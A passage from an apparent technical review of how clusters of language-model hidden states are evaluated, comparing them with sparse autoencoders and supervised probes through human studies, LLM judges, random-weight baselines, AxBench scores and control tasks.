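The most direct method is to show people a cluster's members and ask whether they share anything. Dalvi and colleagues did this with BERT, and people judged 87.1% of the clusters meaningful. But people are good at finding links, so a lenient question will get many yeses. When Shafran and colleagues had people and GPT-5-mini label parts of their mixtures, both could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. Including a few random lists would have shown whether nearly everything in the mixtures has a pattern or whether readers will find one in almost any list.

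Agreement between annotators is a partial safeguard. Three non-experts sorted 29 regions into broad and narrow ones and agreed on all of them. Graduate and doctoral students agreed much less on whether local directions separated meanings or grammatical forms. Across 58 directions, the average agreement between two students was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5-mini agreed with the students more than they agreed with each other, at 0.44.

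Human studies are uncommon in this field. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to the cost and difficulty of labelling units that respond to several unrelated things, and to a tradition of writing explanations for experts. Language models do most of the scoring instead. One model reads the texts on which a neuron or latent is most active and writes a short description. Another model receives only that description and new text, and predicts whether the unit is active on the text. In an early version from OpenAI, the second model predicted the strength of each activation. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.8 with the true strengths for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

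In some later tests, a judge only answers yes or no to whether each text activates a latent, often with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. This can make a description look better than it is. Suppose a latent is active in 1% of texts, and a judge using its description says yes to 90% of the active texts and 10% of the inactive ones. The judge would score 90% on a balanced test, but if it searched ordinary text with the same description, only about 8% of the texts it picked would activate the latent. Feldhus and Kopf add that descriptions are often too general and change with the prompt, and that a high score may partly reflect the second model's skill at matching patterns.

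The score also depends on which examples the judge reads, because the most typical members of a group usually look more alike than the rest. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing 30 members at random from each of 12 clusters. More than 90% of the examples fitted the theme in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% did in only one. Many of the misfits were close to the theme, such as years and the word "date" in a cluster of months and seasons. These clusters group tokens by something other than their hidden states, and the researchers chose some of the 12 deliberately. The percentages therefore don't apply to k-means clusters, but the sampling method would work just as well on them.

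### Telling a cluster from a decoy

An informal 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, posed the question as a choice between two sets of examples. The researcher collected nearly 25 million hidden states from layer 20, subtracted their mean and scaled each to length 1. K-means on a sample of one million produced 64 clusters, and five rounds of splitting every cluster in two produced 2,048.

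In each trial, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as judge and saw two sets of 20 short excerpts, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other was a decoy with one excerpt from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 500 trials at each level of splitting, it was right about 97% of the time, and it did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. For a public sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on the same layer, it was right about 79% of the time. If the judge always recognised some groups and guessed on the rest, these rates would mean it recognised 94% of the clusters and 58% of the latents.

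With 500 trials, chance error is only a percentage point or two, so the gap isn't luck, but it may come from the choice of examples. The judge read 20 excerpts for each group, those closest to the centroid for a cluster and those with the strongest activation for a latent. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates on average, so the judge saw about the top 0.01%. Each latent had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw about half of them. The researcher acknowledges this and suggests that the weaker activations may have confused the judge.

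This advantage doesn't require the clusters to have natural borders. If a cluster's 161,000 members filled a ten-dimensional ball evenly, the 20 closest to the centre would all lie within about 41% of the radius, while the closest half would extend to 93%. Excerpts from the middle of an arbitrary piece of a smooth cloud would therefore also tend to look alike. With 2,048 clusters, the average cluster has about 5,000 candidates, so the closest 20 make up 0.4% of them. The judge's accuracy stayed high at that depth, which is mildly reassuring, but 0.4% is still far from half of the cluster's candidates.

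The test is also easy because a decoy from 20 clusters is about as mixed as a set can be. The judge only has to notice which set is more uniform. If just half of a cluster's excerpts shared a theme, the true set would still have ten that matched, and the decoy would have hardly any. If a cluster contained only the word "the", the judge could pick it from the marked tokens without reading the context. So 97% accuracy doesn't mean 97% of a cluster's members fit its theme, or that the clusters capture more than vocabulary.

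The researcher's own reading of the clusters suggests that some have a recognisable meaning. Several clusters consisted of the word "in", but one had it after verbs, another in medical text and a third at the start of sentences. A large cluster of nouns split into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made little sense. For example, one cluster of verbs split so that "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides.

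### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues measured how much of a hidden state's description people can understand. Their mixtures and sparse autoencoders both write a hidden state as a sum of parts, $\hat x=\sum_i v_i$. A mixture has two parts, the centroid $\mu_k$ and the local offset $W_k\hat z_k$, and an autoencoder has one for each active latent. If $\mathcal I$ is the set of parts that the judges found interpretable, the interpretability fraction is

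$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\lVert v_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

They took 50 hidden states for each method. The mixtures averaged 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29.

The two averages use different criteria. For a latent, a language model decided whether a public description of it related to the current text. Those descriptions came from the texts that activate the latent most strongly, so a weakly active latent could easily fail. For a mixture's local offset, graduate students compared the ten hidden states whose local coordinates were nearest with the ten whose coordinates were farthest. They counted the offset as interpretable if the current text and the near ones shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the far ones. The students could accept any shared concept they noticed, while the language model had to judge each latent against an existing description.

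The formula also gives a higher score to a method with one long part. In the earlier mixture example, the recipe token at (3, 0) had the centroid (2, 0) and the offset (0.8, 0). If only the centroid is interpretable, the fraction is 2/2.8, or 0.71. Adding 10 to every coordinate of every point moves the centroid to (12, 10), which has length 15.6, and leaves the offset unchanged. The fraction rises to 0.95, although the parts mean the same as before. Real hidden states share a large common component. An autoencoder can put this component into its learned offset, which the formula doesn't count.

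The reported spread of 0.2 fits this explanation. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.96 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.196. If the 0.2 is a standard deviation, nearly every hidden state must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. This would happen, for example, if 48 out of 50 were fully interpretable and two were not interpretable at all. The fraction for a mixture would then be close to a single yes-or-no judgement about the region, while the fraction for an autoencoder combines judgements about many latents. A description with only two parts is convenient for readers, but the comparison doesn't show that each part is three times as meaningful.

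### Codebooks against ordinary clusters

Two papers by the same four researchers compare clusters with vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. K-means is the simplest version. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, added a network on each side of the codebook and called the result CLVQ-VAE. An encoder first adjusts a hidden state to give a vector z, and the method finds the codebook vector e nearest to z. A decoder then predicts y, the hidden states at a higher layer. Training minimizes

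$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert z-e\rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. The groups therefore depend partly on what the model does with a token in later layers. (The decoder also receives z itself, so the codebook doesn't have to preserve everything the decoder needs.)

Garg and colleagues then tested whether people could use the groups. They chose 19 sentences from film reviews, about half of which the model had classified correctly. For each sentence, they found the token that mattered most to the prediction and made a word cloud of the other tokens in its group. Fourteen people saw only the word clouds and guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or a negative review.

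| Groups | Guesses that matched the model | Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 78% | 0.86 | 8.4 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 54% | 0.59 | 6.0 |

The result for hierarchical clustering is barely above chance, yet the readers who judged its word clouds often agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.59 means that two readers gave the same answer about 80% of the time, if positive and negative guesses were equally common. They evidently saw much the same sentiment in a word cloud, but it often wasn't the one the model had predicted. Agreement between readers shows that a group looks meaningful, but not that its meaning explains the model's behaviour.

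The study collected 266 answers per method, but on only 19 sentences. Because readers mostly agreed, the two rates correspond to roughly 15 and 10 of the 19 sentences, and the chance error on each is around 10 percentage points. The task also favours clusters that follow sentiment. A cluster of animals would be easy to recognise but would not help a reader judge whether the review was positive.

Language models gave the codebook the highest ratings, but by a smaller margin. Four of them rated how well each method's groups explained the studied model's prediction on three data sets. The mean rating was 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.80 for a sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for hierarchical clustering. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation within each method, which was almost 0.9. The four models' ratings agreed strongly for toxic comments and very little for news topics.

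*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler version, VQLC, which reconstructs the same layer instead of predicting a higher one. One motive was to reduce memory use, because hierarchical clustering took 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. Three language models ranked VQLC, k-means and hierarchical clustering from 1 (best) to 3 on 600 examples, 50 for each combination of four models and three data sets. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 combinations, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one.

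The count of wins makes VQLC look further ahead than it is. Averaging the reported ranks over the three data sets gives these results for three of the models:

| Model | VQLC | Hierarchical clustering | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.91 | 1.72 | 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.93 | 2.04 | 2.10 |

Across the three models, hierarchical clustering is slightly ahead, with an average rank of 1.90 against 1.93 for VQLC. On BERT, the fourth model, VQLC ranked first on all three data sets. K-means is last overall for each of the other three models, but its rank varies widely between data sets. On Llama-2-7B it was 1.19 for news topics, where the judges agreed least, and 2.80 for toxic comments.

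The judges also knew the correct label and the model's prediction, and had to say which group best fitted the prediction. As in the study with word clouds, a coherent group on another subject would not be chosen. Both papers are better evidence about which method explains a classifier's output than about which one finds recognisable concepts.

### Good scores from random networks

The scores so far compare one method with another. A stricter check applies the same scoring to a model that can't contain learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some with their trained weights and some with random ones. In many settings, the latents from random models received automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models,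 and reconstruction quality was also similar.

A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its input is still language. The residual stream carries each token's input vector through the layers, so hidden states for the same token can stay close together. A latent that responds to "the" would then have a short and accurate description. Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely and measuring how abstract the latents are, which might separate a latent for "the" from one for legal language. The cross-seed comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, however, did distinguish a trained GPT-2 from an untrained one, and the trained model's stable latents were less often about spelling.

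In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

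The interpretability test used 200 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then used the description to sort 50 active and 50 inactive texts. The active texts covered a range of strengths, which made the test harder than using only the top examples. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one about 0.87. Even with a random encoder, roughly 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

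The other standard measures gave a more mixed picture. These are the results for one type of autoencoder, averaged over three seeds:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Best single latent as a probe | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

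Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The interpretability test was run only once per autoencoder.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a component of length 0.6 that can point anywhere at right angles to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly at right angles to a given random direction, so the latent can turn until its cosine with that feature is about 0.6. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. The encoder can also learn. A good score for this baseline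 shows that a latent can be readable without pointing exactly along a feature, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder learned nothing.

The random encoder gives a stronger reason for caution, because a reader can describe some of its latents even though they respond to texts that happen to lie far out along a random direction. Neighbouring hidden states tend to come from similar texts, so almost any reasonably compact region of the space may look like a topic.

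Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. The same criticism applies to clusters, which have faced fewer checks.

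### Which controls clusters have faced

No published study seems to have scored the meaning of clusters in a language model with random weights. The researcher behind the decoy test lists this as future work. This gap matters more for clusters than the lack of a seed test because the surrounding words can make hidden states look organised before training, as in Plate's objection to Elman.

Random groups, such as the decoy sets, are a more common control, but a weak one, because every method that puts similar hidden states together will beat them. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) uses a similar control while training a language model, replacing k-means clusters of tokens with a random assignment. This can show whether a model benefits from sensible groups, but not whether the borders between the groups are in the right place, because a random assignment also destroys the similarity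 within each group.

A better version would choose K hidden states at random as fixed centres and assign every other hidden state to the nearest one. These groups would be compact, like k-means clusters, but no optimization would have shaped them. They are the closest equivalent to a frozen autoencoder. Exemplar partitioning also uses fixed centres and works in much the same way. If readers found these groups as meaningful as k-means clusters, the meaning would come from the layout of the space rather than the particular clusters that k-means produced.

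Garg and colleagues compared their codebook with random groups. For RoBERTa on film reviews, an average of 69% of the tokens in a group came from reviews with the same label, and they give 50% as the rate for random groups. That baseline is right only for large groups. Small groups are more one-sided by chance (62% on average for ten tokens), so the baseline would need to come from shuffled labels, as with the clusters chosen by hallucination rate.

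Grouping by token identity is the most important control for readability. A method that put every "the" in one group and every "in" in another would need no language model and would probably score close to 100% on the decoy test. Even fixed token vectors, which don't vary with context, give readable groups. The clusters in *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* include one with numbers, one with punctuation, and one with words such as "National", "House" and "New York".

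Some evidence suggests that clusters do more than group identical tokens. In the codebook for film reviews, "entertainment" belonged to one group when it appeared in a negative review and to another when it appeared in a positive one. Across the models and data sets that Garg and colleagues tested, the main group of between 28% and 76% of content words changed with the label. The separate clusters for "in" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are similar. Both examples show that context affects the groups, but neither measures how much easier these groups are to recognise than groups of identical tokens.

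### A fairer comparison

A fair test would use the same layer and the same text for every method, and compare groups of about the same size. With 2,048 clusters, the average cluster holds about 0.05% of tokens, so the natural comparison is with latents active on about that share of tokens. Comparing 64 clusters with 65,536 latents mixes the effect of the method with the effect of group size.

The examples should be drawn from the same ranks in each group. For instance, a researcher could rank a cluster's members by distance to the centroid and a latent's by activation strength, then take four from each fifth. But a latent's weakest activations add almost nothing to the reconstruction, so counting them equally may put the autoencoder at an unfair disadvantage. The researcher could run the test twice, once with every activation equally likely to be drawn and once with stronger activations more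 likely to be drawn.

The criterion should also be the same. One model could describe every group from 15 examples, and judges who don't know which method produced the group could then use the description to sort new texts into members and non-members. The non-members need to include near misses. Suppose the group is "in" in medical text, but the description is just "the word 'in'". This description would score nearly 100% if the non-members were random tokens, but 50% if they were occurrences of "in" from other groups. Only a description that mentions medical text would pass both tests.

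Running the same procedure on a model with random weights, on random fixed centres and on groups of identical tokens would show where the meaning comes from. If groups of identical tokens scored as well as the real clusters against random non-members but worse against near misses, the clusters would be adding information about context. If clusters from the random model did just as well as the real ones against near misses, that information could have come straight from the surrounding words, without any training. People should check at least part of the scoring, and they should judge many groups, because each extra reader of the same 19 word clouds adds little. With 200 groups, the chance error on a score of 80% would be about three percentage points.

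## How clusters compare with supervised probes

Readers can usually name a cluster after seeing its members. Finding a cluster that detects a concept chosen in advance, such as "legal language", is harder. Supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, are the benchmark for this task.

### The AxBench detection task

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". They took the concepts from automatic descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Each concept has 72 training texts that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that don't, which are ordinary responses from Gemma.

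The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in+}\sum_{j\in-}\Big[\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_j\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{s_i=s_j\}\Big]$$

Suppose two texts about debugging score 0.9 and 0.4, and two other texts score 0.5 and 0.1. Pairing each debugging text with each of the others gives four pairs. The debugging text scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

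Rumbelow ran exemplar partitioning on this task at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The clustering itself used no labels. For each concept, Rumbelow then scored every training text against every region, using the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's tokens and the region's mean. The region with the best AUROC on the training texts became the detector for that concept, and Rumbelow tested it on 36 new positive and 36 new negative texts. These are the average scores, with the other methods' results from Wu and colleagues:

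| Method | Use of the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits a direction | 0.946 |
| Difference of means | Averages each class | 0.946 |
| Exemplar partitioning | Picks one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fits a weight for each word | 0.931 |
| Best sparse autoencoder latent | Picks one of 16,384 latents | 0.911 |
| Latent paired with the concept | None | 0.755 |

The region comes very close to the difference of means, and the two methods are similar. The difference of means subtracts the average hidden state of the negative texts from that of the positive ones. A region's mean, measured from the common centre of all hidden states, is also roughly a difference between two averages, except that the algorithm selects which tokens to average.

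### Labels, genres and word counts

Luck in choosing the best of 5,796 regions can't explain an AUROC of 0.937 on new texts. If all 5,796 detectors gave random scores, the best would reach about 0.68 on the training texts but only 0.5 on new ones. Choosing a region also takes little information from the labels, about 12.5 bits, whereas a probe at this layer fits 2,304 weights.

Still, without labels nobody would know which region to use. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they compared steering methods in *MAXBENCH*, so they used labelled examples to choose one component of a mixture of factor analyzers for each concept.

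The two autoencoder scores differ because they use different latents. The score of 0.755 comes from the latent whose description supplied the concept. Using the labels to choose a different latent closes about four fifths of the gap to the probe. Wu and colleagues think the automatic descriptions partly explain the lower score, because they often name particular words and miss broader meanings.

The bag-of-words classifier is a more serious problem for the regions because it scores 0.931 using only word counts, without any hidden states. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in generated text. One such bias could be authorship, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones.

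Genre is another possible shortcut. The positive texts match the concept's genre, while the ordinary negatives are about 70% general text, 15% code and 15% maths. For a mathematical concept, a detector that recognised only maths would rank the positives above 85% of these negatives and tie with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.925. For a concept from general text, recognising the genre would give only 0.65. Wu and colleagues made the test harder by adding negatives that use a related word in a different sense. GPT-4o-mini wrote these too, so authorship and genre should help less against them. But a word counter still did almost as well as the regions, so the result doesn't show that regions capture more than vocabulary.

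Rumbelow repeated the test with five distance thresholds, using either the region's mean or its exemplar to score the texts:

| Regions | AUROC with region means | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

There are 226 regions and 500 concepts, so some regions must serve as the detector for more than one concept, yet the average AUROC is 0.889. For instance, a region of mathematical text could detect both "terms related to root in mathematical contexts" and some other mathematical concept. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean the region is about the concept.

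The headline figure is also the best of ten settings on the test texts. With 686 or 2,037 regions, the region means beat the best latent by less than 0.01. Exemplar scores rise from 0.832 to 0.914 between the two finest partitions, for no obvious reason. Each partition comes from a single text order, so differences of a few hundredths might disappear if the text were rerun in another order.

### Probes built on regions

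A concept may also be spread over several regions, which a test of single regions would miss. Rumbelow therefore used a probe that covered the whole partition. For each text, it received the share of tokens in each region and predicted labels such as profession, sentiment, news topic and programming language. A comparison probe received the average of the text's hidden states. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the region-based probe reached 82% of the comparison probe's accuracy with 203 regions, 85% with 1,193, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295.

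These percentages overstate how well the regions perform, because guessing also gets many answers right. The comparison probe was 95.9% accurate, so if the two classes in each task were equally common, guessing would reach 52% of the probe's accuracy. On that assumption, 203 regions keep about 62% of the probe's improvement over guessing, and 20,295 regions keep about 80%.

Rumbelow also reports that a probe using one region is 98% as accurate as a probe using one coordinate of the hidden state, but both are weak, at 64.1% and 65.2%. The gap widened when the probes could use five regions or five coordinates, with accuracies of 70.8% and 78.0%.

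The results show that the partition keeps a lot of information about labels the algorithm never saw. But even a fine partition with arbitrary borders records roughly where the hidden states lie. And if many of the regions correspond to particular words, the list of shares would resemble a word count. Running the same probe on word counts and on a partition around random centres would show how much the regions add.

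### Looking for a secret word

AxBench starts with a known concept. Rumbelow also tried a search that had a right answer, which the clustering didn't use. Other researchers had made 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "book", without ever writing it.

For each version, Rumbelow collected hidden states at layer 32 from 500 conversations, using only the two formatting tokens at the start of each of the model's turns, so the secret word was never one of the sampled tokens. Rumbelow partitioned these hidden states and ran the original Gemma on the same conversations. The candidates were the regions that contained hidden states from the trained version but none from the original. To interpret a candidate, Rumbelow ranked the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between each token's input vector and the region's mean.

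In 17 of the 21 models, at least one candidate had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those 17 the word came first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the number of models with a recognisably related region to 19. The search failed for "rock" and "salt", where the word ranked 563rd and 3,979th in the best region.

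Rumbelow chose the region to report for each model after looking for the secret word, which makes the search look easier than it would be in practice. Chance is still unlikely to explain the results, because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and no model had more than 121 regions. If the rankings were random, the word would reach some region's top four in fewer than 1 in 500 models.

Someone who didn't know the secret word would do worse. A rule that considered only the two regions with the largest excess of hidden states from the trained version found the word in 13 of the 21 models. Rumbelow also gave the top tokens to a model that had to guess the word. The tokens helped with "gold", "smile" and "moon" but hurt with "chair" and "flag", where the model often guessed "banner". The layer also matters. For "gold", the method worked well from layers 28 to 36, but at layer 40 the word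 ranked below 89,000th.

This is better evidence for clustering as a discovery tool than the AxBench score, because the search used no labelled examples of the secret word. It is weaker evidence that the regions' borders matter. In 13 of the models, the reported region held at least 240 hidden states, so the trained version differed from the original in a large and consistent way. Subtracting the original's average hidden state from the trained version's might therefore have revealed the same word without any clustering, but Rumbelow doesn't report that comparison.

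### Sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks

Sparse autoencoders have been compared with probes much more broadly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used the hidden state of each text's last token, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic probe to them.

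Researchers tested whether adding an autoencoder helps someone who already has good ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Choosing on validation data prevents the autoencoder from winning just because researchers tried many versions on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without autoencoder probes.

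Kantamneni and colleagues expected autoencoders to help more when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, but found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent responded to the phrase "living room" and had an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Its English description was accurate, but the latent detected the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

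The choice of baseline changed the result a lot. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. In a comparison on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also allowed ordinary probes that learn which tokens to weigh most.

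Later work has narrowed the conclusion but not reversed it. Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts but expect them to be at a disadvantage on known concepts, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the hidden state it came from. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, including one by Gallifant and colleagues that favoured autoencoder classifiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the strength of the baseline matters, but that only a matched experiment could explain the whole disagreement.

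Newer autoencoders haven't closed the gap either. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older autoencoders on a standard set of probing tasks but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial hidden states built from known features, so the labels were certain to match something in the data. Logistic probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. An autoencoder can therefore miss features that are present in the data, and bad labels can't explain the whole gap on language models. Nobody seems to have tested clusters on the 113 tasks.

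### Control tasks

A probe may score well just because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving each distinct word a random label and using that label wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning them word by word.

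Take six words, each equally common and always used in the same role. The real task is to tell verbs from nouns, and a coin toss decides the control labels:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| eat | verb | A |
| write | verb | B |
| send | verb | B |
| flour | noun | A |
| clause | noun | B |
| bread | noun | A |

Suppose the hidden state contains just one number, which is 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns. A probe predicts every real label correctly. On the control task, the best it can do is predict B for verbs and A for nouns, which is correct for four of the six words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and here it is 33 percentage points.

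Now suppose the hidden state has six numbers, with a 1 in a different position for each word. A linear probe can attach any label to any word, so it scores 100% on both tasks and selectivity is zero. The same probe accuracy on verbs and nouns now shows only that the hidden state identifies the word. Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this, because the same words occur in them.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

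| Probe and hidden states | Real task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, linear and neural network probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network probe can also learn nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even a linear probe reaches 96.3% on a network that has learned nothing from context, because the word's identity is enough to predict most tags.

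Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they can be unrealistically simple memory tasks, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't contain the information for a random task, when in fact hidden states that identify each word do contain it.

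A control works best when it tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from step-by-step reasoning into a direct answer will make the answer correct. Copying succeeds more often with hidden states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among hidden states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B.

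AxBench could use a similar control. A researcher could take one positive text from each of 72 unrelated concepts and treat them as a single made-up concept. These texts would have no common subject, though they would share an author. If a region could still separate them from the usual negatives, the separation would come from style or some other side effect of how Wu and colleagues made the data.

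### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can also find information that is irrelevant to the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. A probe still recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses.

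Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. In a related test, replacing them with random vectors before training cut the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Hidden states can therefore contain information from the initial word vectors that isn't required for the later training task but isn't removed by training either.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found a similar gap in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, between the autoencoder latents that align with a truthfulness probe's direction and those that affect the model's output. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off latents that were in both sets changed up to 27% of outputs, while switching off the same number of probe-only latents changed 6%. Even a cluster that matched this probe perfectly could therefore represent information that mostly doesn't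 affect the model's answer.

### What agreement and disagreement mean

When a cluster and a probe both detect a concept, the relevant hidden states probably lie close together in some respect. But both methods read the same hidden states and can exploit the same flaw in the texts. In one of the 113 tasks, a latent distinguished human from AI writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and an ordinary probe for the task was also most active on punctuation. Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence that they detect the concept if it persists after the texts are changed to remove such shortcuts, for example by deleting the final punctuation or translating them.

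If a probe detects a concept that no individual cluster does, the concept may be split between clusters. In Rumbelow's coloured-word prompts, those with blue in brackets make up two of the six regions in the finer partition. Each region alone detects half of these prompts with no false alarms, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Combining the two regions raises it to 1. If combining regions doesn't help, the partition has discarded the information, as the three-region partition did with the bracketed colour. In both cases, the concept could still be important to the model.

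A mismatch can also come from bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and found that a vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, one autoencoder latent matched the vote far more often than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did. The latent's overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. A probe learns the mistakes in its labels along with the concept, so a method that scores below the probe may sometimes be more accurate.

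The most informative result for clusters would be finding a concept that a cluster can detect and a linear probe can't. This could happen if a concept's hidden states formed a clump with other concepts on every side, like grey at the centre of the hue circle. A cluster can separate such a clump from everything around it, but a linear probe can't because its boundary is flat. This advantage has not been tested on AxBench, because Rumbelow scored texts by their similarity to a region's direction instead of by whether their tokens fell inside the region. Scoring by membership, on concepts where a linear probe does badly but a more flexible probe does well, would show whether the regions' borders add information that their directions lack.

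## Whether the model uses the clusters

A cluster can recur in every clustering run, make sense to readers and agree with a probe even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Interventions are the strictest test of use because they change a hidden state while the model is running and measure what the model then does. However, a successful intervention doesn't necessarily show that the cluster's boundaries are correct.

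### Moving towards a centroid and adding a direction

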